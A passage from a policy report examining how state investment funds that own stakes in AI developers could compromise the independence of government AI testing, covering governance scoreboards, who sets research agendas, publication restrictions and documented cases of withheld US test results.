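The Linaburg-Maduell index is the simplest. Carl Linaburg and Michael Maduell of the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute, a private research company, designed it in 2008. A fund can earn up to ten points, one for each kind of information it provides, such as audited annual reports or the size of its stakes in companies. Running its own website earns a fund one point, and giving its office address and contact details earns another. The index's page is still online, but Global SWF found it unclear what date the scores refer to.

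Edwin Truman, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, built a more demanding scoreboard. Its 33 questions cover a fund's structure, governance, transparency and behaviour, including the roles of government and managers in investment decisions. Those are the right questions for this check, but the latest version dates from 2019, so it does not cover MGX, which began in 2024.

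Global SWF's governance, sustainability and resilience (GSR) scoreboard is the only one of the three with current scores. Global SWF's staff use only public information to answer 25 yes-or-no questions about each of 200 sovereign wealth and public pension funds, and each "yes" adds four percentage points to the fund's score. Ten questions cover governance, such as whether the fund publishes audited accounts and details of its portfolio. Ten cover sustainability, and five cover resilience, such as whether a rule stops the government from emptying the fund.

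A fund can therefore lose as many points for having no climate policy as for hiding its accounts. It may also gain points for investing in AI. Global SWF's *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026) changed three of the questions, partly to reflect the growing importance of "adoption of and/or investment in AI". If a "yes" on AI investment counts as much as any other "yes", an investment that creates an ownership conflict could raise a fund's governance, sustainability and resilience score.

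The funds don't pay for their ratings, but 45 of the 200 in the 2025 edition were current or former customers of Global SWF's data platform or training courses. Global SWF discloses this and says it treats all the funds equally. Each year it sends them draft scores and gives them five weeks to respond. Nine of the 14 largest sovereign wealth funds argued their case in 2025 and got higher scores. GIC and Kuwait's fund declined to take part, which may partly explain a low score for either.

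The table lists the newest public scores for funds with a known tie to AI. In July 2026, Global SWF (2026) named the nine funds with perfect scores but released the full report only to subscribers, so most of the scores here are from 2025.

| Fund | Tie to AI | GSR score |
|---|---|---|
| Temasek, Singapore | Founded the testing firm Resaro | 100% (2026) |
| Norway's fund | Owns shares in listed technology companies | 100% (2026) |
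| Mubadala, Abu Dhabi | Co-founded MGX | 92% (2025) |
| Oman's fund | Invested in xAI | 92% (2025) |
| Bpifrance, France | Owns part of Mistral | 80% (2025) |
| QIA, Qatar | Invested in Anthropic and xAI | 68% (2025) |
| GIC, Singapore | Invested in Anthropic | 64% (2025) |
| Kuwait's fund | Backs an AI data-centre venture | 40% (2025) |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | Invested in OpenAI and xAI | Not in the 2025 edition |
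| University of California's investment office | Invested in Arena | Not in the 2025 edition |

MGX is the most serious omission because it has invested in OpenAI. Mubadala's 92% can't be applied to MGX, which is a separate company with its own managers and disclosures. The 2025 edition also omits most of China's many state venture funds, as well as Britain's AI venture fund, which did not yet exist.

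The two Singaporean funds show that the total score has little to do with evaluators. Temasek has a perfect score, but it founded a company that sells AI testing. GIC scored 64%, partly because it publishes only multi-year average returns, but it may invest only abroad and so has no domestic AI company to promote. Neither score would change if Singapore's institute stopped testing Anthropic's Claude models.

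### Whether a high score reflects good conduct

A score based on public documents mainly measures how much a fund discloses. It reflects the fund's conduct only if funds that disclose more also behave better, and there is little evidence that they do.

Global SWF compared its 2025 scores, averaged by country, with an index of perceived public-sector corruption. The correlation was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, so the two measures share about 29% of their variation (0.54 squared). The governance questions alone correlated less closely with the index (0.43) than the sustainability questions did (0.52). The whole score's correlation with political freedom was 0.42.

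Nigeria's fund scored 100%, while the country scored 25 out of 100 on the corruption index, where a higher number means less corruption. Libya's fund scored 84%, while the country scored 18. Cyprus's fund scored only 4%, though the country scored 53 on corruption and is one of the freer countries in the sample.

The scores could still be right about the funds. An honest fund can exist in a corrupt country, and part of the reason for a separate fund is to keep public money away from politicians. Cyprus's fund was also fairly new and had published almost nothing. The comparison is too indirect to settle much because it measures conditions in a fund's country rather than what the fund did. A proper test would check whether funds with high scores had fewer scandals or less political interference in their investments. Global SWF's comparison of scores with investment returns, which gave a correlation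 of 0.38, doesn't test this either.

How quickly scores rise is better evidence that they mainly track paperwork. Libya's fund gained 80 percentage points in about five years. Saudi Arabia's fund, PIF, went from 96% to 100% in 2025 after it began publishing annual updates on environmental and social matters. An organisation can publish a new report in a few months, but changing who really makes its decisions takes much longer.

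Funds also have a reason to seek high scores, because they can use them for publicity. USSA International (2026) promoted PIF's position as joint first in the Middle East and its rise from 71st place in 2021 in a social media post that it filed with the American register of foreign agents. The post does not mention that nine funds received perfect scores in the same ranking and that PIF was not one of them.

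Disclosure is still worth having. Vittori and Kumar (2024) warn in *Sovereign Wealth Funds* that funds without adequate transparency requirements can be ripe for corruption. Disclosure also lets outsiders check for conflicts of interest. Norway's fund publishes the market value of nearly everything it owns, so anyone can look up its stake in Google's parent company and compare it with the models that a government has tested. Nobody can do this for a fund that hides its portfolio. A low score is therefore a good reason to distrust a government's assurance that it has no conflict. Even when a fund scores high, a reader still has to check the published documents.

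In *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, Das, an adviser to the IFSWF, objects to treating the principles as only transparency guidelines. The text supports him, since the principles on operational independence and privileged information concern behaviour. But nobody outside the fund checks whether it complies, so an outsider can usually confirm only whether it publishes what the principles call for.

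### Separating the owner from the regulator

The Santiago Principles and the scores are about the fund, while the OECD's guidelines on state-owned companies are about the government behind it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls on governments to clearly separate their role as owners from their other roles, particularly regulation, because a government might otherwise bend market rules in favour of a company it owns.

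This is much closer to the problem with AI testing. Applied to the United States, it would mean that the Commerce Department should not manage shares in AI developers while it runs the government's AI testing centre. In Singapore, whoever is responsible for GIC's stake in Anthropic would have to be kept away from decisions about testing Claude.

The guidelines do not quite fit either case, however. The OECD wrote them mainly for companies that a state controls, but a sovereign wealth fund typically owns only a small share of a developer. National institutes are usually not regulators, so a government could follow the guidelines fully and still leave its institute and its fund under one minister. Their reasoning applies reasonably well anyway, because an institute's report can change a company's value even if it has no legal force.

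### What the standards leave out

Neither the 24 Santiago Principles nor the three scoring systems deal with research grants, a grant recipient's right to publish, or shares in a company that tests the fund's other investments. Principle 13 requires rules on conflicts of interest, but these apply to the fund's directors, managers and staff. They would cover an employee who personally owned shares in Anthropic, but not GIC's own shareholding in a company that Singapore tests.

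The omission is understandable, since the aim in 2008 was to protect savings from politicians and to persuade other countries that the funds were ordinary investors. De Bellis, a critic of relying on disclosure alone, argues that transparency helps accountability only if it is clear to whom the regulators are accountable. No state was testing AI models for danger in 2008, so the people who rely on a safety test were not considered.

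A fund could therefore follow every principle, earn 100% from Global SWF, and still pay an evaluator on condition that it approved each report. These questions would fill the gap:

1. Does the fund, or any company it owns, give money to a body that tests AI systems, and are the terms public?
2. Can that body publish an adverse finding without the fund's consent, and keep its money afterwards?
3. What percentage does the fund own, directly or through other vehicles, of each developer that the state's evaluator tests and of each firm that sells AI testing?
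4. Can a minister order, block or recommend a particular investment, and does the fund publish each such intervention?
5. Who outside the evaluator sees unpublished results, and does any of them have a say in the fund's decisions?
6. What stops the fund from buying or selling a developer's shares while the evaluator holds unpublished results about it?
7. If the fund has a seat on a developer's board, may its director tell the evaluator about a danger?

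## Third check: who decides what is studied

A funder can influence an evaluator's work by deciding in advance which risks, systems and methods it will pay for, even if it never sees a draft report. An evaluator funded only to study cyberattacks could publish every result in full and still have nothing to report about chatbots that encourage self-harm. This check covers who chooses what is studied and whether they gain or lose from the choice.

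### How a funder steers research

The first tool for deciding what is studied is the wording of the mission, but this is often too broad to exclude much. For example, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, the institute's mission is to provide "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which could cover almost any subject.

Priority lists do more to determine what is studied. In March 2025 the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, enough for 25 grants at the maximum of £200,000. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* listed subjects such as misuse, human oversight and the protection of critical systems, and offered grants to researchers with "clear, tangible security solutions". A researcher who expected to show that a problem had no solution yet would have struggled to write an application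 on those terms. They would probably have taken the idea elsewhere, so the institute would not have had to reject it.

The length of the funding also affects who decides what is studied. A £200,000 grant might pay two researchers for about a year. If they find something unexpected in month ten, they have to apply again to pursue it, under whatever priorities the funder has by then. Researchers with core funding can follow up such a finding without a new application.

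Access to computing power and models further limits what researchers can study. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project to fund research on making AI systems behave as intended. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project offered grants of up to £1 million and Amazon cloud computing credits of up to £5 million, and Anthropic was among its backers. Researchers can use the credits to run large experiments on openly available models, but they still need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

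Hiring shapes what is studied more slowly, but its effect lasts longer. In an early progress report, the British AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, announced that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead its work on societal impacts. Once a subject has a director and a team, they will keep proposing studies of it, while subjects without a team tend to go unstudied even when the mission covers them.

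Researchers also guess what a funder wants and adjust their proposals before anyone asks. This is hard to document because it leaves no rejected proposal. The effect may also be weaker than people assume. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how biomedical scientists responded to targeted calls from America's National Institutes of Health, and found that it took a lot of money to move them even to a slightly different topic. An AI tester can probably switch subjects more easily than a biologist who depends on laboratory animals, so the effect could be larger in AI.

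### What an investment fund adds

Ministries, charities and companies can all use these methods. But an investment fund wants its money back, so it needs a company to own and a product for that company to sell. A tool that checks whether a bank's chatbot gives correct answers can earn money, while a finding that banks should not use chatbots for some purpose earns nothing and shrinks the market for the tool. A fund that invests in "AI safety" will therefore tend to support tests that customers buy on their way to adopting AI, and to neglect findings that would slow adoption. It will also neglect risks to people who are not customers of any company.

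Ministries also want AI to be adopted. According to its announcement, the Challenge Fund's research would increase the use of AI, and the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* mentions plans to "corner a new AI trust industry". But a ministry can pay for a study that leads to no product. The Alignment Project's private backers offer venture capital for commercial alignment products, while researchers whose work could not be sold can apply for a grant. If only venture capital were available, those researchers would have to change subject.

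Unlike a grant-making ministry, a fund that owns shares in a developer has a reason to favour research questions that do not involve that developer's models. A fund that publishes a list of priority sectors, as Britain's AI venture fund does, also signals to founders what kind of testing company to start.

There is no documented case of a state investment fund steering AI safety research in either way. The argument is an inference from what investors need and what other sponsors have done.

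### Sponsors in other fields

The main evidence on other sponsors comes from *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, a scoping review by Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018). A scoping review maps the research on a question without combining the results into one estimate. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues searched three large databases for studies from any field, up to September 2017, and found 36.

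Nineteen of these studies counted what industry funded or worked on, and showed that companies favoured products and activities they could commercialise. Seven used internal company documents, which showed that companies had deliberately tried to reshape whole fields around topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsors could affect their choice of subject.

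The findings of the nineteen studies are the least surprising, since nobody expects a drug company to pay for research on exercise. The studies also can't show that someone else would have studied the neglected questions if industry had not funded research. The documents are stronger evidence because they record intentions.

Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) read 319 internal sugar industry papers from the years before America's National Institute of Dental Research launched a programme against tooth decay in 1971. The industry had sent the institute a report on research priorities, and the institute incorporated 78% of it directly into its first call for proposals. The programme's first priorities omitted research that could have harmed the industry. The money was entirely public, so checking who paid would not have revealed the industry's influence.

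This evidence concerns companies, whereas a state fund also has public aims. It probably applies best to a strategic fund that wants both a return and a successful domestic industry, and less well to a large savings fund with a tiny stake in any one developer.

### Twelve African projects and three joint tests

Adan and colleagues have made the closest study of who controls the agenda in AI testing itself. Their PAAI framework, published in November 2026, is named after its four dimensions. Power covers who decides what to test and who controls the resources. Access means the terms on which others provide those resources. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits where people will use the system. Independence is whether the evaluators can choose their targets, publish, and continue without anyone's approval.

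They divide power into design authority, which is control over the harms, tasks, measures and scoring, and infrastructure authority, which is control over computing power, data, funding and access to models.

The study covers twelve African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. The table groups the results.

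| Who held design authority | Who held infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | 3 | None in one, not assessed in two |
| Shared | Outsiders | 1 | Minimal |
| African team | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| African team | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| African team | African team | 2 | High |
| African team | None needed | 2 | Limited to critique or analysis |

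Control over a study's design has never been enough alone to make researchers fully independent. Masakhane, an African research community, designed a benchmark called Uhura and used it to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI. The team could choose its questions but could study only the behaviour that the companies exposed.

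The second part of the study covers the national institutes' three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Even a rich country could have a minor role, since Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model run in any of the three. The leaders' tools also scored the tasks that Kenya wrote. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya worked on Kiswahili. An evaluator can therefore add questions to a test with little say over what counts as a failure.

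Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their main result is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also relied on public documents, which can't show whether Canada was refused a larger role or never wanted one. Two of the three joint exercises also appear among the twelve African projects, so the second part does not separately confirm the first.

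The study's most important limitation for state money is that it counts philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control. For example, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, paid for its computing with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity. Counting that grant as under Sunbird's control is reasonable for judging whether it could finish its work, but leaves out how Sunbird got the grant and whether it chose a subject that the foundation was likely to support. If grants counted as outside control, only one of the twelve projects, a South African one that ran mostly on university hardware and volunteers, would keep its high rating. Under the study's rule, a sovereign wealth fund's grant would also count as the evaluator's own resource, provided the fund could not take it back.

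### The renamings of 2025

In 2025, ministers in Britain and the United States changed their national institutes' research agendas without needing an investment fund.

Britain's institute began with a wide remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early evaluations: abilities that help people do harm, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control over them. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and harm to democracy. Two case studies the institute released covered misuse and bias, according to We Count's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

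In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The center has since been renamed CAISSI. The table draws on the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle's (2025) letter to a parliamentary committee, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

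| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Left the remit | Bias and freedom of speech | Nothing by name, but the new task list mentions neither fairness nor loss of control |
| Entered it | A team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office on subjects such as child sexual abuse images | Comparing American and adversaries' systems, tracking international competition, and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |
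| Stayed | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and risks from the models themselves | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and voluntary agreements with developers |

The American wording had begun to change earlier. In March 2025 WIRED reported that new instructions for the institute's outside research partners dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them, and added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

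Under the June list, CAISI is also supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", but researchers usually have to study a risk before anyone can demonstrate it. Loss of control was the risk most obviously excluded in 2025. It would be harder to exclude now, given the mounting public anxiety about out-of-control AI agents that ABC News reported in November 2026.

People disagreed at once about how much had changed when the British and American institutes were renamed. Kyle insisted that the British institute's work "won't change" and told Parliament that the new name reflected the team's long-standing priorities (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported both his assurance and his own department's announcement that the institute would no longer focus on bias. In the United States, Carvao (2025), in *Renaming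 US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the core mission remained the same under a new name.

The later British work partly supports Kyle. Five months after the renaming, the Alignment Project expanded research on loss of control. The institute's researchers also kept studying persuasion, which had been on the 2023 list. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people. So the institute dropped bias but still studied some effects on society.

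In his letter, Kyle pointed to work on bias elsewhere in his department, through its AI assurance work and its Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition the government opened in 2023 with up to £400,000. The institute's annual budget is about $80 million, going by ABC News' comparison with its American counterpart. The government still studied bias, but with far less money than a team inside the institute could have had.

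In the United States, the change is easier to see in the models that public reports covered. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Under its new name, CAISI became better known for reports on Chinese models. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a comparison of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks, in subjects such as coding and mathematics. Those benchmarks measure how capable the models are more than how dangerous they are. Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the centre for publicly highlighting how Chinese models compare with American ones.

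CAISI kept testing American models, but a reader of the public reports would have learned more about the faults of foreign models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before release. A government task force on national security testing, set up under CAISI's old name, also continued to grow, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The reports on Chinese models may well be accurate. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites a joint finding by CAISI and the British institute that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

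CAISI stopped publishing in 2026, so its more recent agenda is hard to follow. One clue is a benchmark for chemistry risks that the company Scale published in October through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The benchmark fits the 2025 task list.

These cases also make it harder to blame an investment fund for a change in the research agenda. If a state buys shares in a developer and the state's institute then drops a subject, the purchase may not be the reason, because ministers also drop subjects when no investment is involved. The case against the fund would be stronger if the developer had done badly on that subject.

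### The Haldane principle and elected governments

Britain limits ministers' control over research through a convention called the Haldane principle. Ministers decide how much to spend and on which broad areas, while researchers choose the individual projects, usually by reviewing each other's proposals. The principle is named after Lord Haldane, who chaired a government inquiry that reported in 1918, although the historian David Edgerton has argued that it was invented much later. A 2017 law requires ministers to "have regard to" the principle when dealing with UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, so they must consider it but don't have to follow it.

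The principle would not have prevented the British renaming. It covers individual proposals, so ministers can stop funding a whole subject without breaching it. It also does not cover the institute, which is part of a government department and takes instructions. Kyle wrote in his letter that he had told the institute to take the lead in testing models from any source, open or closed. This instruction widened the institute's choice of models, but a minister could presumably use the same power to narrow it. The principle does not cover buying shares either. The nearest equivalent for a fund is Santiago Principle 9, which keeps ministers out of individual investments.

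A fair objection is that elected governments should set priorities for public research, because taxpayers pay for it and scientists have favourite subjects of their own. Whether a public institute should spend its next million on studying fraud or bias is partly a question of values, which computer scientists have no special authority to answer.

The reply is convincing when the government chooses broad subjects in public. Kyle announced his decision and wrote to the committee that oversees his department, so his critics knew what to object to. A legislature can go further and write the remit into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to do this for the American centre in June 2026. By contrast, Reuters relayed a report in October that Lutnick had invited two White House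 officials to co-manage the centre six months earlier. Such a delay makes it hard for voters to judge a change in who runs the agenda.

The reply is much weaker for an investment fund, because nobody elects its managers and they are instructed to earn a return. Even a government with every right to drop a subject can't then use its institute's lack of findings on that subject as evidence of safety. If the British institute does not test a model for bias, its report on that model provides no evidence about bias, however good the rest is.

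### Signs of a steered agenda

An outsider can compare the evaluator's founding documents with a year or two of its publications, and look for these signs:

- **A listed risk with no publications.** The work may have moved elsewhere, so it is worth finding the new home and comparing its budget and its access to models with the evaluator's.
- **A gap in the list of models tested.** This is most suspicious when the state owns part of the missing developer and the evaluator has published reports on its competitors.
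- **Calls for proposals that ask for products.** Words such as "solutions" and "adoption" discourage applicants who may find that a system should not be used.
- **A subject that loses its staff.** Job advertisements and staff pages often show this before the publications do.
- **Someone else's scoring rules.** An evaluator that contributes tasks but never decides what counts as a failure has limited control over its agenda.
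- **Unpublished instructions.** A minister's public letter leaves critics something to argue with, while a private request does not.

Any of these can have an innocent cause, such as a staff shortage or the lack of a good test. Comparing several evaluators helps to identify the cause. If none of them studies a risk, it may be hard to measure. If evaluators with different funders all publish on it except one, and that one belongs to a state with shares in the developer concerned, the shareholding becomes a more likely explanation.

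## Fourth check: who can delay, change or block results

An evaluator can choose its own subject, test a model well and still have no right to publish what it found. The right to publish may depend on a grant agreement, the agreement that gives the evaluator access to a developer's model, or the rules for government employees. This check looks for anyone who can use these agreements or rules to delay, change or block a result.

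### What each term allows

The mildest term lets the funder read a draft before publication but not require changes. Early access helps the funder spot a trade secret or prepare a response, but a state fund with shares in the developer could also trade on what it read. Outsiders will know about this access only if the report lists who received a draft and when.

A right to comment lets the funder ask for changes, which the evaluator may refuse. Comments often catch real mistakes, but they can also lead the evaluator to make the summary more favourable while leaving the scores unchanged. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical research, cites an example from drug trials in which the odds that a trial's report recommended the new drug were 5.3 times as high if a for-profit organisation had paid for the trial, even after adjustment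 for how well the drug had worked. Readers of an AI evaluation can look for the same pattern by comparing the summary with the scores.

A right to delay lets the funder hold a report back, ideally for a fixed period. Even a short delay can do as much damage as a ban if a decision is made before the report comes out. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) describes a British inquiry by the former judge Sir Stephen Sedley, who observed that Parliament had made a critical decision on minimum alcohol prices without key findings because the Department of Health had deliberately delayed their publication. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so a delayed report can describe a version that nobody uses any more. The sign to look for is a long gap between the dates of the tests and the report.

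A veto means that researchers can't publish results without the funder's consent. Many Australian government funding agreements contain such a clause, according to McCrabb and colleagues. Even if the funder never uses its veto, researchers who know about it may write more cautiously. If the contract is public, readers can find the clause there. Otherwise, the only sign of a veto may be an announced test whose results never appeared.

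Evaluators who get access to an unreleased model usually owe the developer confidentiality. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that this access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. A state that owns shares in the developer benefits from such requirements as a shareholder, even though they don't mention the shares. Developers' own documents can show what an evaluator has not published. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models listed several weaknesses discovered by Britain's institute and none discovered by CAISI, the American testing centre.

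Security classification goes further, because staff who disclose a classified result can face prosecution. The same executive order told the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share these assessments with developers and researchers, as a letter from Senator Budd's office points out. Outsiders can see that the process exists but not how well a model did in it. Senator Sanders's bill would make the Treasury's role awkward by putting half the shares of the largest developers in the same department.

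A termination-at-will clause lets the funder end the contract at any time without giving a reason, so it can affect publication even if it does not mention it. In *We all want to succeed, but we've also got to be realistic*, a study of how medical trials are overseen, one participant called funders "the overall boss", and another recalled funders deciding to close a trial after looking at its recruitment figures. That decision was about recruitment, but a funder could use the same power after an adverse finding. To outsiders, it would look like a contract that ended early or a project that was not renewed, and funders usually have an innocent explanation for either.

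Under the STROBE guide, researchers should state which parts of a study the funder was responsible for, including the decision to publish. AI evaluators could add the same statement to every report with almost no extra work.

### How often government funders press researchers

The best recent figures come from health research. McCrabb and colleagues identified 208 published trials of programmes to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking or drug use. They asked an author of each whether the funder had done any of seven things during that trial, including delaying the results until a better time (such as after an election), asking for different conclusions, and trying to discredit the team.

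The survey received replies for 104 trials, a response rate of 50%. Of the 98 authors who answered these questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one such event. Nine reported reluctance to publish results that the funder considered unfavourable, the most common event. The true figure would be 9% if none of the authors who didn't reply had experienced any pressure, and 59% if all of them had.

The type of funder may matter. Among trials funded by government bodies with other jobs to do, such as ministries and local councils, 28% of authors reported an event. The figure was 19% for dedicated public research agencies, and no author with only industry or charity funding reported one. These groups were so small that chance could explain the whole difference. Still, a ministry with a policy to defend has more reason to dislike a bad result than a research council does, and a strategic fund would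 probably be closer to the ministry.

McCrabb and colleagues think 18% is too low, partly because they surveyed only authors whose trials had been published and so missed any trial that a funder had completely suppressed. But the figure may also sound worse than it is, because authors could answer "a little", a funder who was reluctant about a paper had not necessarily tried to stop it, and all of these trials were eventually published.

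The other surveys, as McCrabb and colleagues report them, cover longer periods and more than one project per person.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| McCrabb and colleagues | Authors of 104 health trials, in several regions of the world | 18% had experienced at least one of seven kinds of pressure during one trial |
| Yazahmeidi and Holman (2007) | Australian public health researchers, with a 46% response rate | 21% had experienced suppression by a government funder in the previous five and a half years |
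| Driscoll and colleagues | Australian ecologists and conservation scientists | Suppression affected 34% of those in government, 30% in industry and 5% in universities |
| A 2015 survey in Canada | Scientists employed by the federal government | In five years, 24% had been asked to leave findings out of a report, and 37% had been prevented from answering journalists |

Yazahmeidi and Holman's respondents mostly described blocked publications, long delays and requests to "sanitise" reports. This survey's result is as uncertain as McCrabb and colleagues', because the same calculation to account for people who didn't reply gives a range of about 10% to 64%.

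The Australian ecologists may be the most useful comparison for national AI institutes, whose staff are also government employees. The gap between 34% and 5% suggests that working inside government matters more than taking government money. However, most of the suppression the ecologists described affected internal communication and media contact, not scientific papers.

### Why the drug industry figures do not carry over

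People who worry about funding often cite a much larger body of evidence on drug companies. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, which combines the results of medical studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review drew on 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as trials with other sponsors to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 trials with other sponsors reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 industry-sponsored trials would.

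These ratios don't show whether state money biases research, because the review compared industry sponsors with all other sponsors. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes this comparison in an earlier version of the review. The other sponsors include governments, so publicly funded trials are part of the baseline, and the review could not detect whether state funders also biased their trials.

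Drug companies and state funds also have different motives. A drug company usually sells the drug being tested and may depend on it for much of its income, while a state fund may own half a percent of an AI developer. Medical trials are also numerous and similar enough for researchers to compare thousands of them. Far fewer evaluations of advanced AI have been published, and they test different models on different tasks.

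The drug evidence shows that the surveys can miss a funder's influence. No author with only industry funding reported pressure to McCrabb and colleagues, yet industry sponsorship is associated with more favourable results across thousands of trials. The health survey included few such authors, which may partly explain the difference. Another explanation is that a company can design a trial to favour the result it wants, and then it has no need to press anyone. An institute could therefore produce evaluations that suit its government even if its staff have no complaints.

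Nobody has surveyed AI evaluators about pressure from their funders. The health surveys show that government funders in democracies sometimes pressure researchers, which justifies asking to see an evaluator's publication terms. The surveys can't support a claim that governments interfere with one in five AI evaluations, because the respondents chose to take part. They also worked in fields where a finding may embarrass a minister but rarely reveals how to attack a power station.

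### Two American cases

A government has withheld AI test results in at least two documented cases, both in the United States. Neither involved an investment fund.

In autumn 2024 researchers attacked several AI systems in an exercise for NIST, the standards agency that houses the testing centre. They got some systems to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks, and found parts of NIST's risk framework too vague to use. A participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team had written a report on the weaknesses and that it never appeared. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites several people who told WIRED that the agency held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

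If those sources are right, officials withheld the report before the new president had given them any order. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the change of government may not be the only reason. It is well documented that the report went unpublished, but the explanation of the motive comes from anonymous sources.

The larger case began in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the new executive order. The reported reason was concern that people could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Asked about the pause, a White House spokeswoman neither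 confirmed nor explained it, saying that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

Security may not have been the only motive for the pause. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause looks partly like a dispute over who should do that work. Transformer reports that CAISI's testing continued. A month before the pause, the Commerce Department had removed the section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation.

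During the pause, on 23 July, CAISI and Britain's institute still published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The report names Kimi K3 but not the American models, so a bank could not use it to find out which American model posed the greatest threat to its network.

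CAISI reportedly also stopped publishing its results on censorship and Communist Party propaganda in Chinese models, which a wish to protect American companies would not by itself explain. The administration's 2025 AI plan had told the centre to study both subjects and publish the results "as appropriate". In August 2026 Khanna, the Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary about the omission and asked for the specific reasons for blocking the centre's reports.

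Budd, a Republican, had already asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In November the White House still did not answer specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News, but said the president had asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks.

Outsiders can't read the current rules for testing either. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. This makes it hard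 to tell who now makes the final decision on publishing American test results.

The government did not need shares in the developers to do this, as with the agenda changes in 2025. If it acquired stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic tomorrow, the centre would not appear to publish any less than before.

### When withholding is right

The American government's stated concern is serious, because an evaluator that published everything would sometimes help the people it was meant to guard against. A full account of how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions for repeating the attack, and a detailed test for biological weapons might list the steps that beginners find hardest.

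Evaluators have their own reasons for secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep some test questions private. If a developer trained its model on the questions, a good score would mean very little. Britain's institute says in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* that it keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and aims to publish only some of its results.

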